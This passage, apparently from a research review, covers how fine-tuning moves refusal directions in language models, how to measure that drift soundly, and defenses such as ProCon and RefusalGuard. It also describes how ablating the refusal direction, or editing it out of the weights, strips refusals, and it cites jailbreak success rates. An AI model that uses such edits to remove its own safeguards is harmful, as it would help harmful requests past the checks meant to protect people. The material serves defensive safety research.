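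A share doesn't measure the size of the update. An update with energy 100 and a share of 1% puts twice as much energy into the subspace as an update with energy 1 and a share of 50%. The size is therefore needed too. Han and Takahashi express it as a percentage, 100 × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, for one matrix at the layer where they measure the refusal direction. Energy is also a poor guide to behavior, since equal amounts in different directions can affect the answers very differently.

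*RefusalGuard* defines a similar ratio for activations, called interference. It estimates how a training step would move a harmful prompt's activation, then divides the length of the part of that movement inside the refusal subspace by the movement's total length. This ratio uses lengths, not their squares, so an interference of 0.1 corresponds to an energy share of 0.01.

Mode subspace overlap compares two updates with each other. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* applies singular value decomposition to each update and keeps just enough of the leading output directions to account for a chosen fraction of its energy, say 90%. This gives two subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions and bases Q₁ and Q₂, and

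overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

which is the average squared cosine of the principal angles. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger. The measure ignores how much each retained direction contributes to its update, so the 50th direction counts as much as the first. Springer and colleagues instead built an overlap score on the Fisher matrix, which takes into account how strongly weight changes affect the model's answers.

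### What chance alone would produce

Take a random direction of length 1 in a space with d dimensions. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The share of its energy inside any fixed k-dimensional subspace therefore averages k/d. Applying this to every direction in a random subspace gives the expected overlap between two random subspaces:

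chance overlap = max(k₁, k₂)/d

Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by about 50/4,096, or 0.012, while two 1,000-dimensional subspaces overlap by about 0.24. An overlap of 0.2 is more than 16 times the chance level in the first case but below it in the second, so it can't be interpreted without knowing the dimensions. If each subspace has 4,000 dimensions, they must share at least 3,904, and the overlap is about 0.98 even if the updates are unrelated. This matters particularly for mode subspace overlap, because keeping a larger fraction of the energy increases k, which raises the overlap expected by chance.

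The energy-kept ratio also has a baseline of k/d. In the 2 × 2 example, half the energy would fall in the subspace by chance, so a share of 0.36 is below chance. Ratios of lengths need a different baseline, roughly the square root of k/d. For a five-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space, the length baseline is 0.035 and the energy baseline is 0.0012.

Guo, Wu and Yiu measured a random baseline when they compared Fisher safety subspaces before and after rounds of fine-tuning. The subspaces had about eight dimensions in a space of 131,072 LoRA weights. Random subspaces of that size had an average cosine of 0.006, while the actual subspaces had an average cosine of 0.82 after three rounds, so chance can't explain the similarity. But their method merges the old directions into the subspace after every round, which guarantees some similarity that a random baseline can't correct for.

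Random subspaces are also too weak a baseline. Updates to the same matrix tend to share some directions whatever the training text is about, because the text passes through the same model. A fine-tuning update and a safety update may therefore overlap more than chance only because both are updates to that model. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* uses two stricter comparisons. The first compares the overlap between harmful and safety-related updates with their overlap with an update from training on mathematics. The second, used for energy and behavior, replaces the safety update's leading singular directions with a random selection of its singular directions. This tests whether the leading directions differ from the update's other directions, not just whether the update differs from random noise.

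### Sampling error

A refusal direction is an estimate from a limited number of prompts, and a different set of prompts would give a somewhat different one. With thousands of dimensions, the errors in two independent estimates are usually close to orthogonal, both to each other and to the true direction. If the true direction has length L and the error in each estimate has length e, then

cosine between two estimates ≈ L² / (L² + e²)

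When the error is half as long as the direction itself, the cosine is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The 37-degree rotation in run A gives the same cosine, but here the model hasn't changed. Using four times as many prompts halves the error and raises the cosine to about 0.94.

Nguyen and colleagues measured this error in versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They resampled their 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts 64 times and extracted the direction each time. The cosines stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the post-trained Qwen3-8B models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. A cosine of 0.75 in an early layer of one of those Qwen models after fine-tuning would therefore not be evidence that the direction had moved.

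Using the same prompts before and after fine-tuning cancels some of the error, because an unusual prompt tends to shift both directions the same way. The prompts could still be unrepresentative, so extracting the direction from separate sets of prompts also helps. Joad and colleagues sometimes drew several independent samples of 32 refused and 32 benign prompts and computed the cosines between the resulting directions. Huang and colleagues tried five prompt configurations on their Llama reference model and got an average cosine of 0.939.

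Measurements of behavior are also noisy. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma model twice with the same settings, always choosing the most likely next token, and the model's response changed from refusal to compliance on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. With 60 test prompts and a refusal rate near 50%, the sampling of prompts alone gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

### Two questions that studies often merge

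A geometric measure can show that a direction has moved, but not whether it still controls refusal. That takes an intervention, and there are two different things to find out:

- Does the old direction still work in the new model?
- Does the new model have a direction of its own that does the job?

To answer the first question, one can repeat the ablation and addition tests in the fine-tuned model, using the direction from the original model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested directions from base models in their post-trained versions. The refusal direction transferred poorly, although a truthfulness direction transferred well. Post-training is a much larger change than most fine-tuning, so this result shows that the old direction can stop working but doesn't show that it usually does after fine-tuning.

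The second question requires a direction extracted from the fine-tuned model itself. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ablate it and calculate

relative drop in refusals = 1 − (refusal rate after ablation)/(refusal rate before)

Before any fine-tuning, their Llama-3-8B refused 97% of 60 harmful test prompts, and ablation removed 69% of those refusals, a relative drop of 0.69. This ratio becomes unreliable when a model rarely refuses. After three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, their Mistral-7B refused only 15% of the prompts, or about nine, and the relative drop was −0.29, meaning that ablation increased refusals, but only by two or three prompts. When they repeated one of the training sequences with three random seeds, the drop averaged −0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.36, so it could easily have been positive. For a model like this, adding the direction and checking whether refusals return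 is more informative.

The two answers can differ. If the old direction no longer works but the new one does, the model still refuses but produces refusals differently. Its users are no worse off, but a monitor or defense that relies on the old direction may fail. The old direction can also keep working after the extracted direction has rotated far from it, because several quite different directions can control refusal in the same model, as Wollschläger and colleagues showed.

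Sometimes neither direction accounts for the refusals. After Llama-3-8B was trained on stored refusals during fine-tuning, ablating its own direction removed only 6% of them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that this doesn't prove refusal had spread over many directions, because they extracted directions from only one layer and a single direction in another layer could be responsible.

### A protocol for a sound test

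1. **Fix the layer, token position, prompts and number of directions in advance.** Choosing the best layer separately for each model would confuse a change in the direction with a change of place. A sweep over other layers is still useful as a second step, in case the mechanism has moved.
2. **Resample the prompts.** Extract the old and new directions from each resample, and compare their cosine with the cosine between two independent estimates from the original model. Only a clear difference between the two counts as drift. Measure the length too.
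3. **Compare every overlap with a control.** Random subspaces of the same size give the chance level. An update from an unrelated task shows how much any two updates to the model overlap.
4. **Ablate both the old direction and the new model's own.** Repeat the intervention with other directions to check that the effect is specific, as *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) does by adding random unit vectors. For ablation, random directions are a weak control, because each contains only about 1/4,096 of an activation's energy on average. A direction that separates cooking questions from travel questions would be a harder test.
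5. **Test behavior on prompts that played no part in finding the directions.** Include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and use a judge suited to each. In one of the fine-tuned Gemma models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, a classifier for harmful content put over-refusal at 0%, while a search for typical refusal phrases put it at 36%. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so the classifier had marked the unnecessary refusals as safe.

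## How far does fine-tuning move safety directions, and does holding them still help?

Refusal directions move during ordinary fine-tuning, and penalizing that movement usually leaves the model safer. This is decent evidence that the movement causes some of the loss of safety, but it isn't conclusive. Several of the methods also add safety data or change how training begins, and the main experiments don't penalize the movement of an unrelated direction for comparison.

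### How far the directions move

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* tracks three chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, through ten epochs of LoRA on harmless data (6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples). At several checkpoints, the researchers extracted the refusal direction again and computed its cosine with the original. The direction drifted steadily in all three models, with the largest change in the first epoch. The drift grew with depth in the Llama models, while the middle layers moved most in Qwen2. The researchers suggest that the direction moves most early on because the training loss starts high, which makes the first updates large.

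The models refused less often over the same training. Across two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate rose from 6.1% to 61.2% in Llama 2, from 5.7% to 71.3% in Llama 3 and from 18.9% to 69.1% in Qwen2. Any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, so these figures may overstate the harm. But scores from a GPT-4o judge, which rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5, also rose substantially, from 1.20 to 3.33 in Llama 2.

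*RefusalGuard* separates three changes that could each weaken refusals. The activations of harmful prompts can leave the refusal subspace, the subspace itself can rotate, and activations can crowd towards the edge of the refusal cone inside it. The researchers measured all three in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a four-dimensional cone:

| | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with a penalty |
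|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between activations and their projection onto the old subspace | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Length of that projection, relative to the start | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Drift of the re-extracted subspace | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Average share of the largest cone coordinate | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| ASR | 7% | 41% | 12% |

Interference (the share of a training step's movement inside the refusal subspace) would be about 0.03 here by chance. From the beginning, training pushed along the refusal directions more than chance would predict, and the push got stronger.

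The fifth row concerns crowding. An activation with four equal coordinates sits in the middle of the cone. If one coordinate dominates, the other three are close to zero, and a small push can make one of them negative, which moves the activation outside the cone. The evidence for this change is weaker than for the other two because the reported numbers are inconsistent. If the largest share averages 0.53, the average entropy of the four shares (a measure of how even they are) can be at most about 1.21, but the paper reports 1.25.

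The "ordinary training" in the table is representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes all the model's weights and trains small modules that edit the activations at chosen layers, so there is no ΔW in the usual sense. However, the same paper reports similar changes, and a rising ASR, with LoRA fine-tuning on ten harmful examples.

Fine-tuning can leave a model's activations almost unchanged overall. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fully fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The average cosine between activations before and after training never fell below 0.96. Something important could still have changed. If an activation goes from (10, 1) to (10, 0), the cosine is 0.995, even though the activation has lost its second coordinate, which refusal might depend on.

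Chopra then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. The cosines between the resulting feature lists were much lower, falling to 0.557 at layer 22 for logical inference and 0.707 for refusal training. Some of this drop is probably an artifact, because each feature switches on only above a threshold, so a small change in the activations can turn many features on or off. Chopra doesn't test how much a random change of the same size would lower the cosines.

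Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly affects early layers, because it flipped 30 features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method lists ten features for each direction of change it flags as unusual, so these counts only show that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By both cosine measures, safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7.

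### ProCon: penalizing drift along one direction

If drift causes the loss of refusals, then preventing drift should preserve them. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* tests this with a method named ProCon, which adds a penalty to the normal training loss:

L = L_task + α × (average over training examples of Σ |r̂ᵀh_now − r̂ᵀh_start|)

The sum runs over every layer and every token of the training answer. If a token's activation had a projection of 2.0 onto the original refusal direction r̂ before training and has 2.5 now, the token adds 0.5 to the sum, however far its activation has moved in other directions. The penalty acts on training examples, which are mostly harmless, and doesn't constrain the re-extracted direction itself, but that direction still drifted less in all three models.

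The researchers tried a light penalty throughout training (α of 0.1 or 0.2) and a strong one (α of 1 or 2) during a warm-up phase only. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples to the training data. The table gives the average ASR for each combination:

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
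| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty in warm-up only | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Safety examples, no penalty | 35.3% | no result | no result |
| Safety examples and light penalty | 17.0% | 12.5% | 21.2% |
| Safety examples and warm-up | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

The third row is the cleanest test, because only the penalty changes. The penalty prevented 59% of the rise in ASR in Llama 2 and 65% in Qwen2, but only 13% in Llama 3. Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within 0.2 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning in every model, so the penalty didn't work simply by stopping the model from learning. Using the strong penalty throughout made the models even safer, but they learned the task less well.

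Warm-up avoids that problem by applying a strong penalty for about four epochs for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2, followed by ordinary training. It is surprising, on the simplest version of the drift account, that this works so well, because the direction is free to drift once the penalty ends. The researchers argue that the early updates cause most of the damage. In support, they found that keeping a very light penalty after the warm-up changed the ASR by at most about 3 points, and not always downward. They also extended ordinary fine-tuning to the same total number of epochs, which made safety worse, so the extra training doesn't explain the benefit.

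But a warm-up can help without using the refusal direction. SWAT, an earlier method, starts by shifting more of the learning to parts of the model that seem to do little harm to safety when they change. Its ASR was 27.8% in Llama 2, 31.4% in Llama 3 and 55.9% in Qwen2. The Llama 3 figure is lower than with ProCon's warm-up. So part of ProCon's gain may come from a more careful start to training, regardless of its effect on the direction.

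The safety examples could also explain the lower ASR. In Llama 2, they lowered it to 35.3% on their own, and adding the light penalty lowered it further to 17.0%, so both contributed. There is no run with the examples alone for Llama 3 or Qwen2. Llama 3's best result, 9.2%, could therefore come much more from the data than from the penalty. SWAT reached 11.0% with the same data.

The pattern was similar when the researchers mixed 100 harmful examples into Llama 2's training data. The ASR was 67.1% with no defense, 56.0% with the light penalty, 46.4% with safety examples alone, 39.8% with warm-up, and 15.2% with warm-up and safety examples.

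ProCon's ablations also compare penalizing every layer with penalizing only the last one. In Llama 2, the last-layer version reached 48.3%, compared with 28.8% for all layers. This fits the idea that the model builds up refusal over many layers, but the difference could also arise because penalizing every layer makes the overall penalty stronger. None of the ablations tests holding an unrelated direction still. If that worked nearly as well, the refusal direction would have little to do with ProCon's success.

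*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) offers a rival explanation that predicts much the same results. It attributes the damage to the answers in ordinary fine-tuning data, which move an aligned model from some initial restraint towards answering. Drift might be how the model stores this general tendency to answer more readily. A penalty on movement along the refusal direction would oppose that shift too, so ProCon's results fit both explanations. When the researchers replaced the training answers with refusals, the ASR fell to zero. This is a fairly weak test, since one would expect a model trained on refusals to refuse.

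### RefusalGuard: penalizing movement inside a subspace

*RefusalGuard* applies its penalty to several directions at once. Let h be an activation before a ReFT module edits it, h̃ the activation afterwards and P the projection onto the refusal subspace. The loss is

L = L_task + λ × (average of ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²)

where the average covers the edited token positions, with one such term for each edited layer. Suppose the first two coordinates span the subspace and a module changes an activation by (0.3, 0.4, 2). Only the first two numbers count, so the penalty is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The much larger change in the third coordinate is free.

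The method uses no safety examples and no warm-up. With λ = 0, it becomes plain ReFT, which makes that run the right comparison. The researchers varied λ in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| λ | Cosine with the old subspace | ASR | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 27% | 77.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 17% | 77.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 9% | 76.4% |
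| 0.5 | 0.89 | 7% | 74.9% |

This is better causal evidence than ProCon's combined results. As the penalty gets stronger, the activations stay closer to the old subspace and the attack success rate falls, eventually returning to its original 7%. Utility drops by 3.2 points, mostly at the two strongest settings.

RefusalGuard is also an easier test because it freezes the later layers, which leaves training fewer ways around the penalty than LoRA or full fine-tuning would. A similar result with LoRA would be stronger evidence about weight updates. The ablations vary the size of the cone, the layer and the strength of the penalty, but don't replace the refusal subspace with another of the same size.

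The paper's main comparisons are less informative because they compare RefusalGuard with LoRA, which differs in both training method and penalty. After training on grade-school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 34% to 39% with LoRA and 3.5% to 5% with RefusalGuard, depending on the test set. Its mathematics accuracy was 81.0% with LoRA and 79.3% with RefusalGuard. Training on medical questions and general instructions gave similar results. After training on ten harmful examples, the ASR on one set of requests was 70.5% with LoRA and under 1% with RefusalGuard, but the gap in mathematics accuracy was wider, with 76.0% for LoRA and 67.0% for RefusalGuard.

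### Classifiers that screen other models

Some developers place a separate guard model in front of a chatbot or agent to detect harmful requests. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three of these guards on 2,000 Alpaca examples for three epochs, using LoRA on compressed weights. They took 32 directions per layer from the original guard's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then tested a penalty on movement along those directions:

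L = L_task + λₜ × (average over safety prompts of Σ ‖F ⊙ U(h_now − h_start)‖²)

The sum runs over the chosen layers. The rows of U are the 32 directions, F holds a weight for each, and ⊙ multiplies each coordinate by its weight. The researchers call these Fisher weights, but each is the average squared activation along its direction. Computing them involves no gradients, so F isn't the Fisher information matrix described earlier. The strength λₜ starts at 0.1. During training, it rises when the gradients of the task and the penalty point in opposite directions and falls when they align.

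| | | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Refusals | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| | Drift in the subspace | 0 | 48.6 | 30.4 |
| LlamaGuard-3 (Meta) | Refusals | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| | Drift in the subspace | 0 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| WildGuard | Refusals | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| | Drift in the subspace | 0 | 17.2 | 17.2 |

These refusal rates come from only 20 harmful prompts, so each prompt changes the rate by 5 percentage points. Guards are meant to label requests, but Hossain and colleagues searched their output for refusal phrases, and the original LlamaGuard-3 gave an ambiguous response to 18 of the 20 prompts. They don't report how accurately the fine-tuned guards label requests, which a company using one would most want to know.

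Granite Guardian's collapse is hard to interpret. After fine-tuning, all of its outputs were ambiguous, and the distance between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero. The researchers interpret this as the destruction of its safety geometry, and suggest that guard models are especially fragile because they concentrate safety in a few directions. But the model produced incoherent text for every prompt, so it may have lost every other distinction along with the one between harmful and harmless prompts.

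They also found that 77% of the movement in Granite's activations, by length, lay inside the 32-dimensional subspace. Roughly one of the 32 directions separates harmful from harmless prompts. The others describe how prompts vary within each group, and directions like those would pick up much of any large change, whether or not it concerned safety. The 77% figure therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning targeted safety.

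WildGuard is the most useful test of the drift hypothesis, and its results count against the hypothesis. It drifted least of the three models but still lost most of its refusals. Adding the penalty raised the number of prompts it refused from one to four without reducing the drift. In a larger test scored by LlamaGuard-3, WildGuard's attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning without the penalty, but fell to 3.6% with it. The researchers think the penalty sharpened the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts.

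The safety data could also be responsible. The penalty uses 80 prompts, half of them harmful, throughout training, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use them at all. The reported results include no run that uses the prompts with equal weights or a fixed λ, so it's unclear which part of the method matters.

### Does LoRA move safety directions differently from full fine-tuning?

LoRA did far less damage to safety than full fine-tuning when Guo and colleagues trained on 100 Alpaca examples. But its low rank doesn't prevent it from doing just as much damage with more training. In *Skin-Deep* (2026), every tested model except Gemma complied with all 50 harmful prompts after LoRA training on 200 benign examples, and Gemma had complied with all of them after training on some smaller sets.

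*The Intruder Threshold* (2026) describes how Shuttleworth and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. In matrices tuned with LoRA, some of the leading singular vectors were nearly orthogonal to every singular vector of the original matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues called these vectors intruder dimensions and found none after full fine-tuning.

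Suppose we add a rank-1 update σbaᵀ to a large weight matrix whose largest singular value is 10, where a and b are random unit vectors. With thousands of dimensions, b is nearly orthogonal to the original singular vectors. If σ is 0.5, the update only slightly perturbs those vectors. If σ is 50, the update dominates, and the new matrix's leading output direction is an intruder almost exactly equal to b.

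An intruder should therefore appear once the update is strong enough. *The Intruder Threshold* predicts that strength for each layer, and its prediction is within a factor of two in 82.2% of layers. Real LoRA updates produce intruders somewhat earlier than the theory predicts for randomly placed updates. Forgetting also increases sharply at around the predicted strength. Shuttleworth and colleagues had already shown that intruders cause forgetting, since changing the intruders' singular values restored what the model had forgotten. *VeFA* (2025) adds that counting intruders isn't enough, because in some layers of RoBERTa-large, an older language model, a moderate number of intruders carried a large part of the update.

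All of this work concerns forgetting in general, not refusals. The model learned to refuse before fine-tuning, so intruders could plausibly damage that behavior, but an intruder that doesn't respond to harmful prompts might not affect it. The same intervention could test this by shrinking the intruders in a LoRA model that has stopped refusing and checking whether the refusals return.

### Does reinforcement learning move them less?

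Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point, so one might expect safety directions to move less than in supervised fine-tuning. The available evidence is about behavior, and no one seems to have tested this directly by training the same model both ways on the same tasks and comparing how far its refusal direction moves.

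Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, study reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct. They report that this training maintains or improves safety on five sets of harmful prompts. At 32 billion parameters, they compare their own model with two supervised models that other groups built from the same Qwen model. The supervised models learned from different data, so the training method isn't the only difference.

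They also offer a theoretical explanation. Think of each answer as following one of several paths. A path earns the reward with probability g and is safe with probability s. If β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model, ideal training changes the probability p of each path to

p_new ∝ p_old × w, where w = e^(g/β)

and the average safety changes by

Cov(s, w) / (average of w)

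where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when safer paths tend to earn more reward, and both quantities use the starting model's probabilities. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely paths and β = 1. The unsafe path always earns the reward, and the safe path never does. The weights are then e ≈ 2.72 and 1, so the probability of a safe answer falls from 50% to 1/3.72, or about 27%. If both paths earn the same reward, the probability doesn't change.

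No answer to a request for a bomb recipe earns a mathematics reward, so the formula predicts no loss of safety on that prompt. But the theory assumes that training can adjust the model's response to each prompt independently. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the theorem doesn't rule out the possibility that updates that improve its mathematics also change how it responds to harmful requests it never saw in training.

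Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, come closer to comparing movement along a direction, though they run the experiment in reverse. They reduced or removed the refusal direction d in the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For complete removal, the edit is

W′ = W − ddᵀW

for each matrix that writes into the running total of activations. The average refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts fell from 90% to 6%. They then fully fine-tuned the edited models. After supervised training on general instructions, the models refused 61% of the prompts again. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that a model of human preferences scores highly, they refused only 7%.

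This can't show which method moves directions less, because the two kinds of training used different data and settings. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing them. About 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, which teach refusing directly. Reinforcement learning only gave harmful answers a low reward, and a model that almost never refuses has few refusals to reinforce.

What happened to the weights is more revealing. Glass and colleagues measured how much of the deleted component had returned:

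recovery = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

The recovery averaged 0.4%. Supervised training brought back most of the refusals but hardly restored the original direction, so the amount of movement along d would have been a very poor indicator of how much the behavior had changed.

### Persona vectors and other traits

The same approach extends to traits other than refusal. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, directions in activation space for traits such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and hallucination (making things up). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method can automatically extract a trait's vector from just a written description of the trait. A developer can then monitor whether a model's activations shift along the vector.

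It isn't clear how well the vectors keep their meaning when the model changes. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, doesn't settle whether its map of traits still holds after fine-tuning. Encouragingly, when the standard procedure failed to find a direction in one model, the researchers recovered it by transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned model.

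Persona vectors also offer another way to prevent drift, known as preventative steering. During fine-tuning, one adds a multiple of the vector v to the activations:

h′ = h + cv

and removes it when training ends. Suppose that fitting a set of sycophantic answers requires activations to move two units along v. If steering supplies those two units, training has little reason to change the weights to produce them. Without the added vector, the model should then be less sycophantic than if it had learned the shift itself. ProCon and RefusalGuard make movement along a direction costly, whereas preventative steering makes it unnecessary.

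Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested how preventative steering affects refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the rate of the trained trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. Adding the steering vector at its highest strength (c = 3) only partly prevented this, as sycophancy still reached 28–76% and hallucination 70–95%.

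Monitoring only the trait would have missed large differences in safety. Both datasets taught their traits thoroughly, but Llama's ASR was 8% after the sycophancy data and 61% after the hallucination data. Steering against hallucination then lowered the ASR far more than it lowered hallucination. The ASR fell from 61% to 22% in Llama, from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen and from 91% to 6% in the larger Qwen. Most of this drop came at steering strengths of 1.25 or less, where the models still hallucinated in over 96% of cases.

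Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination vector is partly entangled with refusal. If so, the added vector would absorb some of the change that normally weakens refusals. Measuring the angle between the two directions would be an easy first check, but they don't report it. The protection was also incomplete, since the Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of a different set of unsafe prompts.

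Steering against sycophancy had smaller, mixed effects. Llama's ASR rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while its compliance on the other set of unsafe prompts fell slightly. In the larger Qwen model, the ASR ended where it started, at 48%, but compliance on the other set rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes could be noise. General knowledge scores hardly moved within any series of runs, so a developer who checked only those and the target trait would have missed the changes in safety.

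## Can safety be separated from general learning?

Steering against hallucination changed how often models refused, so a direction meant for one behavior can affect another. If the directions that matter for safety also matter for everything else a model learns, protecting them will interfere with new training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this overlap in *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, later retitled *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They ran four experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found no subspace that governs safety alone.

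### Keeping only part of an update

Their starting point is the alignment subspace, meaning the leading singular directions of the difference between a model's aligned and base weights. They fully fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update inside the alignment subspace:

W_new = W_aligned + PΔW

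As a control, they replaced the leading directions with singular directions chosen at random from the alignment update. They scored the mathematics models on grade-school problems and used GPT-4o-mini to rate the other models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

The alignment subspace held no more of either update's energy than a random subspace of the same size. But the part inside it had a larger effect on behavior. These are the results of keeping a quarter of the directions:

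| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Leading quarter | Random quarter | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | Mathematics accuracy | 13% | 21% | 16% | 36% |
| | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2 7B | Mathematics accuracy | 20% | 24% | 23% | 30% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Mathematics accuracy | 47% | 53% | 50% | 61% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
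| Qwen2.5 3B | Mathematics accuracy | 61% | 64% | 63% | 72% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics accuracy | 74% | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 2.12 |

The leading directions raised harmfulness more than random directions did in all five models, and they raised mathematics accuracy more in four of the five. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply directions in which any change has a large effect, whatever the training teaches.

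They also say that the directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally, but the figures support this only roughly. In Llama-2 7B, the leading quarter produced 36% of the full rise in harmfulness, and the random quarter produced 10%. For mathematics, the shares were 40% and 30%. By this measure, the leading directions had a bigger advantage for harmfulness than for mathematics in four of the five models. The subspace might therefore be slightly more related to safety than to mathematics, though many of the accuracy differences are only one percentage point and could be noise.

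The experiment also measures harmfulness only in models trained on harmful answers, so it leaves out the case that worries most developers, in which harmless data weakens refusals as a side effect. The damage in that case might lie inside the alignment subspace or outside it, and these results don't show which.

### Removing that part instead

In the second experiment, the researchers mixed 20% harmful answers into the mathematics data and fine-tuned on the mixture. This time they removed the part of the update inside the alignment subspace and kept the rest, hoping to reduce harmfulness without reducing mathematics accuracy, but both fell together. Removing the leading directions reduced mathematics accuracy more than removing random ones did, without a disproportionate gain in safety.

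Incoherence and blanket refusal don't explain the pattern. In the two smaller Qwen models, scores on the general knowledge test MMLU stayed within about one point across all the projections, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts.

The removal results appear as plots. The accompanying table seems to report the opposite operation, since both scores rise as the subspace grows, but it still shows what happens when part of a mixed update goes missing. For Llama-2 7B:

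| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.74 |
| Leading half of the directions | 25% | 2.15 |
| Random half of the directions | 26% | 2.09 |
| All | 30% | 3.08 |

The random half kept 60% of the gain in mathematics but only 26% of the rise in harmfulness, so the trade-off in this model wasn't the proportional one that Ponkshe and colleagues describe. The alignment subspace doesn't explain this, because random directions did slightly better on both measures. A defense that trims updates should therefore have to beat both the untrimmed model and random trimming of the same size.

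Small differences in these tables don't mean much. Keeping 99% of the directions should leave an update almost intact, but in Llama-2 7B it removed about a quarter of the rise in harmfulness, even when the directions were random. The procedure itself may weaken updates, perhaps through rounding.

### Comparing updates and activations

A safety subspace could still exist outside the leading alignment directions. If it did, alignment and harmful training should share it, since they push safety in opposite directions. In the third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues computed the mode subspace overlap between alignment, useful and harmful updates. Every pair overlapped more than expected by chance, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. Alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model.

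This may partly reflect how the updates were produced. The useful and harmful updates both start from the aligned model and use the same short training recipe, whereas the alignment update starts from the base model and reflects a company's entire post-training. The researchers partly addressed this by safety-tuning two base models. In those models, the useful update overlapped most with the safety update, which is even harder to reconcile with a separate safety subspace. But these models weren't very safe. Safety tuning lowered Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for Meta's own chat version, so the update may contain little of what makes a well-aligned model refuse.

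In the fourth experiment, the researchers ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets (competition mathematics, harmful questions and toxic statements) through the models and compared the dominant directions in the activations. The directions for harmful and useful prompts overlapped more than would be expected by chance. In some cases, the two harmful sets overlapped less with each other than with mathematics. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the mathematics with harmless prompts from a refusal dataset.

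### What a high overlap can hide

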